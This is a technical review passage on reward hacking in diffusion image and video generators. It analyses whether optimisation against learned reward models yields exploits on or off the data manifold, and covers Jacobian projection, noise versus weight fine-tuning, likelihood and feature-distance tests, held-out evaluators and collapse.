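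In video editing, an exploit can remove motion. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) found that optimising the latent representation of edited videos reduced their motion by 55 percent and reward-guided fine-tuning reduced it by 61 percent, while the score for matching the text improved in both cases. The paper also tested evaluators on clips with suppressed or faked motion. An existing motion-quality score agreed with the majority of human viewers in only 23 percent of these trials, compared with 87 percent for the paper's own reward model, which was trained to take motion into account.

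A nearly still video can look real. *CoRe* (2026), which trains reward models for video, uses genuine recordings with static or unstable motion as examples of low quality. It argues that a network trained only to tell real videos from generated ones learns to recognise realness, so its gradient pushes the generator towards real-looking videos whether or not they are good.

### The objection that these pictures aren't natural data either

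A defender of the off-distribution view can cite the cat-textured mouse and the deformed tennis racket as evidence, since neither occurs in nature. The objection largely succeeds for the mouse. A cat's texture nearly always appears with a cat's shape in ordinary photographs, so the training data do little to determine how much weight each feature should have. The weight on texture is therefore partly arbitrary, much like the coefficient of x₂ in the earlier example in the plane. The tuned generator separates texture from shape, producing a combination missing from ImageNet. The picture is therefore a candidate for off-manifold exploitation under the definition used here, even though people can describe what changed.

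The racket is a weaker example for the objection, because a picture that could not be a real photograph can still be typical of the generated pictures the evaluator was trained on.

Real photographs avoid the problem. *Position* (2025), which argues against applying one standard of beauty to all pictures, collected photographs that deliberately break conventional rules, for instance in their lighting or composition. A language model wrote two prompts describing each photograph, one with the unconventional style and one without it, and a generator made a conventional picture from the second. HPSv3 scored both pictures against the first prompt. Only the photograph had the requested style, but the conventional picture scored 5.90 points higher on average. In the simple preference formula, that gap corresponds to a 99.7 percent chance that people would choose the conventional picture.

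That error involves no optimisation. To connect gradients with errors on real photographs, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched for pictures in which a vision-language model sees an object that isn't there. They used a one-step diffusion model and adjusted C, the numerical encoding of its prompt, to minimise

−log p("Yes" | x) − log(1 − q(x)),

where x is the generated picture, p the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether it can see the object, and q the confidence of a separate detector that the object is present. The second term prevents the search from simply drawing the object.

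Augustin and colleagues then searched billions of pictures from the web for real ones similar to each generated picture. They kept those in which the model reported the object and the detector did not, and searched again for pictures similar to these. For 380 objects and three vision-language models, this yielded about 608,000 pictures. The same procedure starting from text descriptions, without gradients, yielded about 340,000. One model reported a leopard in pictures of beads, and another reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs.

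They also hand-checked 3,800 of the pictures found with gradients. The object was present in 5.2 percent and another 7.8 percent were ambiguous, which leaves 87 percent as clear errors. Training one of the models on such pictures raised its accuracy on a separate set of difficult cases from 56 to 68 percent.

These results show that a gradient passed through a generator can lead to errors that also occur on pictures from the web. They don't show how often this happens, because Augustin and colleagues kept only the successful matches, and some generated pictures may have had no real counterpart. The evaluators also answered questions about objects rather than predicting preferences, although some newer reward models, including UnifiedReward, are built on similar networks. A more direct test of the on-manifold view would be to repeat the search with HPSv2 or PickScore and have people judge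 the real pictures it returned.

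## Whether the gradient's path through the generator keeps outputs on the manifold

A reward gradient can change an output only by changing the generator's noise or weights. Ordinary adversarial attacks on classifiers alter the pixels directly. If a generator can make only realistic pictures, it might pass on the part of the gradient that points along the data manifold and block the part that points off it. Exploits would then lie on the manifold even if the reward model's worst errors lie elsewhere.

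### Why the normal component cancels

Huang and colleagues prove that if every output of the generator G lies on a smooth surface, then every column of its Jacobian J = ∂G/∂z is tangent to that surface. For any noise z and any direction w in noise space, G(z + sw) traces a curve on the surface as s varies, so the curve's velocity is tangent to the surface. By the chain rule, the velocity at s = 0 is Jw, and each column of J is Jw for one of the coordinate directions.

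Now split the reward gradient into its tangent and normal components, g = g∥ + g⊥. For every w,

(Jᵀg⊥) · w = g⊥ · (Jw) = 0,

because g⊥ is normal to the surface and Jw is tangent to it. Only the zero vector has a zero product with every w, so Jᵀg⊥ = 0 and

Jᵀg = Jᵀg∥.

A small step ηJᵀg in the noise moves the output by about ηJJᵀg∥, which is again tangent to the surface.

In the earlier example in the plane, the data lie on the horizontal axis and the learned score has the gradient g = (1, 0.5). One generator confined to the axis is G(z) = (z, 0), whose Jacobian J is the column (1, 0). Then Jᵀg = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 1, and the output moves along the axis, where the learned and true scores rise together. In the version where the true score peaks at x₁ = 2, Jᵀg is still 1 at that point, so the projection does not prevent the on-manifold exploit.

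### Data that lie only near a manifold

The off-manifold part of the reward gradient cancels exactly only if the generator can produce nothing but points on the manifold. *D-Flow* (Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues, 2024) points out that a deterministic diffusion sampler run in very small steps is invertible, so every possible image, including pure static, has a noise input that produces it. The Jacobian of such a generator never maps a nonzero gradient to zero.

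Their own result is that the sampler weakens the gradient more in some directions than in others. Let time t run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished picture. For a sampler with N steps of size h, J is a product of N matrices of the form

(1 + haₜ)I + hγₜVₜ,

where I is the identity matrix, the noise schedule determines the numbers aₜ and γₜ, and Vₜ is the covariance of all the clean pictures that could have led to the unfinished picture at time t. If these clean pictures do not vary in some direction, Vₜ adds nothing there, and the first term shrinks the gradient because aₜ is negative. If they vary a lot, the second term makes up for the shrinkage. The formula assumes a perfectly trained network.

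The size of the effect is easy to compute for Gaussian data. If the data have standard deviation s in some direction, the exact generator multiplies the noise by s in that direction. Backpropagation through the generator multiplies the gradient by s, and the generator then multiplies the resulting change in the noise by s again. A step of size η therefore moves the output by ηs² times the gradient. With s = 1 along the manifold and s = 0.01 off it, the generator shrinks the off-manifold part of the step by a factor of 10,000 relative to the rest.

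In the plane, such a generator would be G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0.01z₂). When the output has moved from 0 to 4 along the axis, it is only 0.0002 above it. But if the learned score stopped rising along the axis at x₁ = 4, the gradient there would point straight up, and the output would keep moving upward, ten thousand times more slowly than if the gradient acted on it directly. The generator therefore keeps outputs near the manifold while the learned score still rises along it, but after that it only slows their departure.

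The choice of optimiser also matters. Plain gradient ascent keeps both factors of s. Adam divides each component's step by the recent size of that component's gradient, so it would move z₁ and z₂ at about the same rate, which removes one of the factors. Ben-Hamu and colleagues use L-BFGS, which estimates how the gradient changes from place to place and takes longer steps where it changes slowly. If that estimate were exact and the reward were −‖x − a‖² for some target a, a single step would take this simple generator's output to a, however far off the manifold a lies.

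In one of Ben-Hamu and colleagues' examples, the output passed through realistic pictures of various bulbuls, a family of songbirds, on its way to the target. The target was a real photograph with a tenth of its pixels hidden, so the gradient was unlikely to point off the manifold. We can't assume the same when the gradient comes from a learned reward model.

### Guidance with and without the Jacobian

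Huang and colleagues tested the projection in a guidance method called Flow Map Reward Guidance, in which the gradient acts on the unfinished picture xₜ. The method uses a flow map, a network that jumps from xₜ directly to the finished picture X(xₜ). The reward model scores the finished picture, and its gradient g gives one of two updates to xₜ:

- with the Jacobian, λ(∂X/∂xₜ)ᵀg;
- without the Jacobian, λg.

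Guidance without the Jacobian needs less memory because the gradient does not go back through the network. In Huang and colleagues' example pictures, it reached a higher reward but added artifacts, while guidance with the Jacobian preserved more of the picture's normal features.

In a larger comparison, they guided FLUX.1-dev with a weighted sum of HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore and CLIP. They measured the results on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether pictures generated from 553 prompts contain the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. With 100 network evaluations per picture, the guided GenEval score was 0.800 with the Jacobian and 0.766 without it. The flow map without guidance scored 0.668. Most of the gap between the two guided scores came from colours and counting. GenEval does not measure realism, so this gap is only indirect evidence about the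 manifold.

Both versions also relied on early stopping. They applied guidance only until t = 0.25, and the flow map then finished the picture on its own. Huang and colleagues varied this stopping time for the version with the Jacobian, reporting the best GenEval score over several settings:

| Guidance ends at | 30 network evaluations | 100 network evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0.25 | 0.768 | 0.800 |
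| t = 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| t = 0.75 | 0.745 | 0.787 |
| t = 1 (no early stopping) | 0.748 | 0.779 |

Without early stopping, the images showed artifacts of over-optimisation even though the gradient had passed through the generator's Jacobian. With these reward models, the projection alone did not prevent those artifacts.

The exact theorem can't explain the gap between 0.800 and 0.766 either. Its proof assumes that the flow map takes every unfinished picture to the manifold. Both versions end with an unguided jump from t = 0.25, so under that assumption both would finish on the manifold, whatever happened before the jump. The gap must come from something else, such as errors in the learned flow map, slight variation of the data off the manifold, or differences in how the two versions move along it. The two versions also used different step sizes and numbers of gradient steps.

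Gaussian data help to explain how the Jacobian and early stopping work together. Huang and colleagues show that, for data with standard deviation s, a small change in the unfinished sample at time t changes the finished one by a factor of

Mₜ = s / √((1 − t)² + t²s²).

This factor is s at the start and approaches 1 at the end, because the generator hardly changes a nearly finished picture. The generator therefore filters early changes strongly and late changes very little. If the reward gradient is constant, with a component of 1 in each direction, and λ = 1, the output moves in total by the integral of Mₜ² over the guided period with the Jacobian, and by the integral of Mₜ without it. The table compares a direction along the manifold (s = 1) with one off it (s = 0.01).

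| Where the gradient acts | Movement along manifold | Movement off manifold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the finished output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At all times, without Jacobian | 1.25 | 0.053 | 23 |
| Until t = 0.25, without Jacobian | 0.28 | 0.0029 | 98 |
| At all times, with Jacobian | 1.57 | 0.016 | 100 |
| Until t = 0.25, with Jacobian | 0.32 | 0.000033 | 9,700 |
| On the starting noise, one step | 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

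Even without the Jacobian in the update, the rest of the generation process partly filters the change. In this model, early stopping alone keeps the output about as close to the manifold as the Jacobian alone, and using both is about a hundred times as effective as using either. The GenEval scores have the same order, with 0.766 for early stopping alone, 0.779 for the Jacobian alone and 0.800 for both. This support is weak because the first two scores differ by about the sampling error for four pictures per prompt, and because real reward gradients change during generation.

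Early stopping also preserves variance, an effect that does not involve the manifold. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, the data fill a whole line. Guidance with the Jacobian until t = 1 leaves 9 percent of the original variance, while exact sampling from the tilted distribution would leave 73 percent. Stopping at t = 0.3 also leaves 73 percent. Projection can't prevent the loss of variance caused by guidance until t = 1, because no direction is normal to the data and so there is no normal component to remove.

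The Jacobian mattered less when the reward peaked near the manifold. In tests where the reward measured agreement with a blurred or incomplete photograph, guidance without the Jacobian did about as well as guidance with it. This fits the filtering account, since the gradient of such a reward already points mostly towards real photographs.

### Noise that the generator never saw in training

Tang and colleagues found that noise optimisation can produce outputs outside the generator's distribution, even though it should constrain outputs more than other methods do, because its gradient passes through the entire generator and the weights never change. They call this out-of-distribution reward hacking, distinguish it from hacking that exploits shortcuts in the reward function, and describe it as common in noise optimisation.

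In the simplest demonstration, a small diffusion model learned to produce points spread evenly over a ring with an inner radius of 0.8 and an outer radius of 1.2. The reward was the negative squared distance to the point (1.4, 1.4), which lies about 2 from the centre. A generator that had learned the ring perfectly could get no closer to that point than the ring's outer edge. After 1,000 steps of gradient ascent on the noise, every sample had left the ring.

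They saw a similar effect with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the prompt "black duck". The reward was brightness, the average value of all pixels. After 50 steps the duck was white. A picture of a white duck is realistic, so the generator departed from what it usually produces for that prompt, but not necessarily from the manifold of natural pictures. In both examples the reward is a simple formula with no learned errors, so they show drift but don't test how a reward model judges the results.

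Tang and colleagues attribute the drift to improbable noise. The network trained on Gaussian noise and can make large errors on noise that a Gaussian would almost never produce. The projection theorem does not cover this case because it assumes the generator maps all noise to the manifold.

Probability density is a poor guide to whether noise is typical. The vector of all zeros has the highest density, but random noise is never close to it. Ben-Hamu and colleagues look instead at the length r of the noise vector, which in n dimensions has the log-density

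(n − 1) log r − r²/2 + constant.

The probability density of the length r of Gaussian noise with n components is greatest at r = √(n − 1). For FLUX's noise, which has 65,536 components, this is about 256, and almost all random samples have a length within 2 or 3 of that value.

Tang and colleagues' test also detects unusual patterns among the components. They cut the noise into m short pieces zᵢ of k components each, usually k = 2, and compute

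M₁ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢ‖ and M₂ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖.

Both should be near zero for Gaussian noise, since the average piece is close to zero and the components are uncorrelated with variance 1. A standard inequality limits the probability of a value as large as M₁ to

2 exp(−mM₁² / (2k)),

and a similar one covers M₂. They repeat the calculation for 100 random reorderings of the components, and the smallest probability they find is the result, P(z). The test is very sensitive to some changes. If every one of 65,536 components has shifted by 0.03, which would be impossible to notice in any single component, the bound for M₁ is below one in a million.

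Other changes can pass the test even though they make the noise extremely unusual in the one direction that matters. In the Gaussian example with s = 0.01, moving the output 0.1 off the manifold requires a move of 10 standard deviations in one direction of the noise, and the probability of such a value is about 10⁻²³. But if the noise has 65,536 components, the move lengthens the whole vector by only about 0.2, well within the length's normal spread of 0.7. If the move is spread over many components, M₁ and M₂ barely change either.

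To keep the noise typical, Tang and colleagues add its average log probability over random reorderings to the objective. This slowed the optimisation slightly when they rewarded brightness on prompts for black animals, or darkness on prompts for white ones, but the pictures matched their prompts much better. They also compare pairs of pictures with almost the same reward, made with and without the added term. At equal brightness, the rabbit in the "black rabbit" picture was more likely to have stayed black with the term, so its benefit is not just slower optimisation. However, these are selected examples, reported without a success rate.

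The added term made less difference with learned rewards. When Tang and colleagues optimised the aesthetic score, HPSv2 or PickScore without it, P(z) fell much more slowly than when they optimised brightness. These scores may be able to rise a long way through noise that the generator handles well, which would favour the on-manifold view. Or the noise may move in unusual directions that the test does not detect.

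Results can still get worse if the search runs too long. When Huang and colleagues ran ReNO as a baseline, its results were best after about 50 steps and then declined. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) tested ways of searching a generator's latent space for images that change a classifier's answer. A search that treated the latent space as flat produced off-manifold changes. Searches that accounted for its curvature, but measured distance with pixels or fragile classifier features, often ended at on-manifold adversarial examples.

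### Changing the weights moves the surface

The projection result applies to changes in the noise z and does not carry over to fine-tuning, which changes the weights θ. The columns of ∂G/∂z are tangent to the surface of generator outputs because changing the noise moves the output along this fixed surface. Changing the weights moves the surface itself, so the columns of ∂G/∂θ can point in any direction.

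In the plane, let the generator be G(z) = (z + a, b), with weights a and b that both start at zero, so that it initially produces only points on the horizontal axis. The derivative of the output is (1, 0) with respect to a and (0, 1) with respect to b, so the gradient on the weights is (1, 0.5), the same as the gradient of the learned score. A step of size 4 moves every output by (4, 2), so an output that started at (0, 0) ends at (4, 2), where the learned score is 5 and the true score is 0. The gradient on the noise still points along the generator's surface, but that surface no longer coincides with the data.

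Real networks have fewer degrees of freedom relative to their task, and low-rank adaptation restricts them further. Fine-tuning also averages the gradient over many pictures, so components normal to the manifold partly cancel when they differ from picture to picture. A change that raises the score for most pictures, such as a red tint, still accumulates.

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, compared a fixed generator with a fine-tuned one. For the fixed generator, they trained an extra network f that changes the starting noise from z to z + f(z), by minimising the average of

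½‖f(z)‖² − r(G(z + f(z))).

The first term approximates the KL divergence between the distribution q of the changed noise and the standard Gaussian p. The approximation is good if f changes only slowly with z. Putting two distributions through the same function cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so

KL(G(q) ‖ G(p)) ≤ KL(q ‖ p).

The penalty on the noise therefore also limits how far the distribution of pictures can move. This is compatible with Zhai and colleagues' proof that closeness in noise does not guarantee closeness in pictures, because their proof concerns individual noise vectors and the inequality concerns whole distributions. The limit can be loose, though. Shifting all noise by 10 in one direction produces a KL divergence of only 50 nats, yet a generator could stay within that divergence while making only pictures that it originally produced less than once in 10²¹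 draws.

When the weights change, the two distributions no longer pass through the same function, and the inequality does not apply. Eyring and colleagues illustrated the difference by rewarding SANA-Sprint, a one-step generator, for redness, defined as the red value minus the average of the green and blue values. Fine-tuning the generator's weights made the pictures unrealistic. Changing only the noise also made the pictures redder, but they stayed closer to the original generator's output and lost little of their ImageReward score.

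They then used ImageReward, HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIP together as the reward, training both versions on one-step generation. The table gives GenEval scores.

| Sampling steps | Original generator | Fine-tuned weights | Fixed weights, changed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

With the same reward, the fine-tuned generator did worse than the original, while the noise-based version did better. More steps improved the original generator but made the fine-tuned one worse, possibly because the altered weights act on the picture at every step and their effects add up.

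These results favour fixed weights, but the noise-based version also had a KL penalty. Eyring and colleagues describe the corresponding penalty for fine-tuned one-step generators as intractable. A fine-tuned generator kept equally close to the original in some other way might have done better.

### Backpropagation through one step or two

Fine-tuning methods also differ in how much of the generation process the gradient passes through. In *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of DRaFT on a generator that makes ImageNet pictures in two steps. DRaFT-1 passes the gradient back through the last step only, while DRaFT-2 passes it through both. The generator made pictures of bullfinches, and the reward was CLIP's score for how well the picture matched the word "red", "Picasso" or "watercolor". Every method started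 from the same noise.

DRaFT-1 kept the bird and its surroundings but made the pictures less sharp and added fine adversarial artifacts, including red shadows, small cubic shapes and patchy textures. DRaFT-2 changed the whole picture, colouring everything red for "red", and damaged its quality much more.

The chain rule suggests why the two differ. Let y be the unfinished picture after the first step and x = F(y, θ) the finished one. Then

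dx/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂y)(dy/dθ).

DRaFT-1 uses only the first term and treats y as fixed. Since y already determines much of the picture's layout, training mainly changes the details that the last step adds. DRaFT-2 also uses the second term, so training can change the layout and the overall colour.

Ben-Hamu and colleagues show that, for a perfectly trained network, the factor ∂F/∂y is proportional to the covariance of the clean pictures that could have led to y. This factor therefore suppresses changes in directions where the data do not vary. The first term does not contain it, which is consistent with the fine artifacts of DRaFT-1. DRaFT-2 includes both terms, so backpropagating through more of the generator adds a partly filtered path without removing the unfiltered one. As a result, more backpropagation does not reliably mean more projection when the weights are free to change.

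Jacq and colleagues present example pictures without human ratings. An entirely red picture is not necessarily less natural than a sharp one with small adversarial textures, since some real photographs are almost entirely red. DRaFT-2 clearly moved further from the generator's usual bullfinches, but the experiment does not show which method moved further in the directions normal to the manifold.

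Jacq and colleagues also tested the noise-based method of Eyring and colleagues. At a similar reward, its pictures tended to be further from the original generator's distribution. It mostly shifted the overall colour, towards blue for the "Picasso" reward and towards white for "watercolor". Jacq and colleagues argue that changing the starting noise can affect only coarse features, while these rewards also depend on fine ones.

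Filtering may itself explain part of this. If the score rises fastest in a direction off the manifold, a generator confined to the manifold must move further for the same gain. If only a fifth of the gradient's length is tangent to the manifold and the score is roughly linear, a tangent move must be five times as long as a move along the full gradient for the same gain. On-manifold attacks on classifiers had to go about four to six times as far as unconstrained ones. A fixed generator's outputs could therefore move far from its usual pictures while staying on the manifold, and end at an exploit there.

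### Telling a filter from slower optimisation

Passing the gradient through the generator can also shrink the step in every direction. A run that moves more slowly will have exploited the reward model less after the same number of steps, and this may have happened with MIRA. The comparison between 0.800 and 0.766 used an equal number of network evaluations, which does not rule this out.

A better experiment would use the same generator, reward model, prompts and starting noise in every run, and vary only whether the gradient updates the noise, the weights or the finished output. It would save outputs throughout each run and compare those with equal reward-model scores, regardless of step count. If the generator merely slows the optimisation, outputs with the same score should be equally far off the manifold in every run. If it filters the gradient, outputs from the noise run should be closer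 to the manifold than others with the same score.

Measuring an output's distance from the manifold requires a known manifold. Stutz and colleagues' program for drawing letters could provide one, and so could the linear subspace in Guo and colleagues' simulation. The reward model would have to learn from noisy labels on points from the manifold, so that it could make errors both on and off the manifold. The experimenters would define the true score everywhere and could check each output against that score.

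A second test would be to continue every run until its score stops rising. If the generator blocks the normal component, the noise run should level off at a lower reward than the run that changes the output directly. If the generator only delays normal movement, the noise run should eventually reach the same reward, and its noise should become increasingly improbable as it does. If the true score falls while the outputs stay on the manifold and the noise stays typical, the exploit must be on-manifold.

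## Which distribution counts as the manifold, and how departure from it is measured

Whether an output counts as off-manifold depends on which distribution a researcher compares it with and how they measure the distance. Some of the disagreement about whether exploits are on or off the manifold comes from these two choices.

### Three reference distributions

Researchers compare outputs with natural data, with the pretrained generator's outputs for the same prompt, or with the reward model's training data. The projection theorem of Huang and colleagues concerns the generator's training data. Tang and colleagues call a sample out-of-distribution when the pretrained generator would not have produced it. In their tests with black and white animals, they judge this by using CLIP and a second image-text network to score how well each picture matches its prompt. For Ye and colleagues, the manifold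 is that of the reward model's training data, and they write that reward models are accurate only near it.

The choice changes the verdict on several of the outputs already described. The entries below are judgements, since nobody has measured these distances.

| Output | Natural pictures | Original generator, same prompt | Evaluator's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| White duck for "black duck" | Inside | Mostly outside | None, because brightness is a formula |
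| Mouse with a cat's fur | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Deformed tennis racket | Outside | Probably inside | Probably inside |
| Oversaturated picture | Inside unless extreme | Mostly outside | Depends on how saturated |

Only the mouse gets the same answer in every column. The racket is off-manifold when compared with photographs, but probably on-manifold when compared with the evaluator's data, which includes generated pictures. The oversaturated pictures that Hong and colleagues obtained by training on HPS are harder to classify, because nobody has checked whether they are more vivid than anything HPS's annotators saw.

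The evaluator's training data is the right reference for judging whether the evaluator is extrapolating. Natural data is the reference for judging whether a picture looks real, and the original generator is the reference for measuring how much training has changed the output. A KL penalty that keeps a tuned generator close to the original does not guarantee that it stays close to the evaluator's training data. For example, HPSv2 dates from 2023 and FLUX.1-dev from 2024, so HPSv2's annotators cannot have compared any FLUX.1-dev pictures, and its training data may not cover FLUX.1-dev's distribution.

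The evaluators are also trained in stages, on different data. Hong and colleagues describe HPSv2 and PickScore as versions of CLIP trained further on human preferences, the aesthetic score as a small network on top of CLIP's features, and ImageReward as built on BLIP, a network similar to CLIP. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures from the web, so it may represent an unusual photograph well even if no annotator ever compared anything like it. In that case, only the step from features to preference is an extrapolation. Most of these evaluators also score a picture together with its prompt, so an ordinary picture and an ordinary prompt can still form a pair that is rare in the training data.

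### Likelihood under a generative model

Some generative models assign a probability density p(x) to every picture, so a simple test is to call x off-manifold if p(x) is low. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tried this with Glow, a normalizing flow, which turns a picture into Gaussian noise through an invertible function and can therefore compute p(x) exactly. They trained Glow on one dataset and applied it to another, such as SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The table gives −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher density.

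| Glow trained on | New pictures from the same dataset | Foreign pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

In both cases, Glow assigned higher density to images from the dataset it was not trained on. A difference of 1.075 bits per pixel value, over 3,072 pixel values, means that a typical house number has about 2³³⁰², or 10⁹⁹⁴, times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The problem was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. A Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs.

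Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem in two other kinds of model, including PixelCNN, which PixelDefend used. The low likelihoods in the PixelDefend experiments are still evidence that adversarial changes are unusual, but a high likelihood would not have shown that a picture was normal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 also assigns higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images.

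How can a model rate house numbers so highly and never generate one? Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, answer that a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability, if its volume is small enough. Their example is a mixture of two Gaussian clusters in three dimensions. The main cluster has standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The other has σ in only one direction and ε in two, and it receives a small share δ of the samples. The ratio of the densities at the two centres is

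p(small cluster) / p(main cluster) = δσ / ((1 − δ)ε).

With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁷, the density is ten times higher in the small cluster, yet only one sample in a million comes from it. The small cluster varies in fewer directions, as simple pictures do.

A diffusion model's likelihood largely measures how simple a picture is. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that searches for the pictures to which a diffusion model assigns the highest density. The sampler found blank, blurry or cartoon-like pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. On a dataset of faces, the model's likelihood estimates had a 97 percent correlation with the amount of information in the picture. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) ranked 12,000 generated pictures by likelihood and found that the top ones had simple content and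 clean backgrounds but were not necessarily of high quality.

Whether a likelihood test detects an exploit probably depends on the style the reward model favours. When Clark and colleagues tuned a generator to make pictures that JPEG compression could store with little loss, it produced plain backgrounds and smooth shapes. With the opposite reward, it produced dense fine detail. Both runs moved away from the generator's usual pictures, but a likelihood test would probably flag only the detailed ones and rate the plain ones as more likely than ordinary outputs.

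One repair is to flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Ordinary samples usually have a lower density than the peak, so a foreign picture near the peak can outrank them (*Machine Learning*, 2025). But a foreign picture can also have a typical likelihood. For example, a noise vector whose components all equal 1 has a typical length for Gaussian noise and therefore a typical density, so it passes this test, although random sampling would never produce it. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) discusses cases in which foreign pictures pass such tests.

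Kamkari and colleagues add a second check, on the local dimension, which is the number of directions in which the model's data vary around x. They add slight noise to x several times and collect the diffusion model's denoising directions, which point almost straight back to the manifold. The number of independent directions among them estimates the number of normal directions, and subtracting it from the number of pixel values gives the local dimension. They accept x only if its likelihood and local dimension are both high. The second check catches foreign pictures that are too simple, but a deformed racket in an otherwise detailed picture would probably pass both checks.

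*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) perturbs each picture before computing its likelihood, more strongly the less it resembles a stored collection of familiar examples. This restores the expected ranking of familiar pictures above unfamiliar ones, even when the flow receives meaningless noise in place of the picture, which suggests that the comparison with the stored examples accounts for most of the improvement. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) replaces the single likelihood with the responses of many parts of the model, but it tests whole batches and cannot identify which output in a batch is out-of-distribution.

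### Reconstruction error

Another test encodes a picture, decodes it and measures the difference, on the assumption that a model reconstructs familiar pictures better. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) generated a picture from very improbable noise and searched for the noise that would reproduce it. The search found noise of reasonable likelihood, but the reconstruction was poor, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 19.64 decibels, or a typical error of about 10 percent of the pixel range. This picture would have passed a test based on likelihood alone but failed one based on reconstruction error, so the two tests can complement each other.

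The reconstruction test is difficult to apply to noise optimisation because the generator stays unchanged, so a perfect search would reconstruct every output exactly, including exploits. An invertible diffusion sampler can in principle reconstruct any picture. Any remaining error comes from the search and the finite number of steps, and it need not grow with distance from the data. An autoencoder loses information, but its errors can be larger than the changes of interest, as they were in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Shamir and colleagues. Plain pictures are also easy to reconstruct, so the test is somewhat biased towards simple pictures, as likelihood is.

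### Distance in feature space

Most studies of generators compare pictures by the features that a pretrained network computes from them. The best-known measure, the Fréchet inception distance, fits a Gaussian to the features of each set of pictures and compares the two Gaussians. With a single feature, it equals

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the means and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations.

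Suppose the reference distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator that shifts every picture by 1 and keeps the full variety gets a distance of 1, and the shift might be exactly the change of style that people wanted. A generator that produces only the average picture also gets a distance of 1, even though it has lost all variety.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, object to existing diversity measures for this reason. They use "reference mismatch" for cases where the original generator's pictures and the pictures people prefer have different features. Measured by distance from the original generator, improvement then looks like damage. Their proposed measure ignores the shift and compares only the spread of the two sets, so it would give the first generator a distance of 0.

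Feature distances also depend on which differences between images change the network's features. Zhai and colleagues measured the drift of noise optimisation with CMMD, which compares CLIP features, and the aesthetic score they optimised is also computed from CLIP features. If the two use the same version of CLIP, any defect that leaves its features unchanged affects neither the distance nor the score. A rise in the aesthetic score always involves a change in the features. CMMD can register that change, but it doesn't distinguish a change in the picture's content from a faint pattern, added by the optimiser, that distorts the CLIP features. Jacq and colleagues attribute the fine artifacts in their DRaFT-1 pictures to this kind of exploitation of CLIP.

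### Held-out evaluators that share pretraining

A held-out evaluator can test for exploitation without measuring distance from the manifold. If the optimised score rises while the held-out score falls, the optimiser has probably found an error in the reward model. This doesn't show whether the error is on or off the manifold, because the two evaluators could disagree about either kind of image.

Agreement between the evaluators is harder to interpret. Suppose each score is the true score plus an error, the two errors have equal variance, and their correlation is ρ. If an optimiser raises the first evaluator's error by Δ without changing the true score, the held-out evaluator's score rises by about ρΔ. With ρ = 0.7, the held-out score would rise by about 70 percent as much as the first evaluator's score, despite no real improvement. The calculation assumes that the errors stay correlated in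 the same way under optimisation, which nobody has established for these models.

The usual checks do not rule out such a correlation. When Tang and colleagues optimised the aesthetic score, HPSv2 or PickScore, they used the other two as held-out evaluators, but all three build on CLIP. The held-out scores fell without their noise constraint, which is good evidence of exploitation, but the fact that they did not fall with the constraint is weaker evidence that exploitation had stopped. Clark and colleagues found that tuning on PickScore also raised HPSv2 scores, which could reflect better pictures, shared errors or both.

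Evaluators with a common origin can respond differently to the same training. When Hong and colleagues trained a generator on HPS, the aesthetic score rose along with HPS, but PickScore showed no consistent upward trend. They also found deformed objects after training on HPS, on an object detector, on a fine-tuned language model that checks the prompt, and on HPS and the detector together, so rewards with different origins can miss the same defect. An evaluator needs to be sensitive to the defect, and its errors need to be independent of the reward's. The object detector behind GenEval is independent of CLIP-based rewards, but on the pairs of clean and defective pictures, a detector usually scored both the same.

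### Collapse

In collapse, a generator makes nearly the same picture from every draw of noise. Jena and colleagues show six pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn from SDXL after DRaFT training on PickScore. The pictures score highly but no longer vary in pose and background. A test applied to one picture at a time can't detect collapse. If the repeated picture is good and typical, it has a normal likelihood, a small reconstruction error and a small distance from the data, however often the generator repeats it.

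Jena and colleagues argue that collapse follows from the training objective. For a given prompt, let p be the distribution of outputs and x* the output with the highest reward. Then

E[r(x)] = ∫ r(x) p(x) dx ≤ r(x*),

because an average cannot exceed the maximum. If x* is unique, the two sides are equal only when p puts all its probability on x*. Maximising expected reward with no other term therefore favours a generator that always makes x*. Randomly switching off parts of the reward model during training, which Clark and colleagues tried as a remedy, only replaces r with a different reward that has its own maximum.

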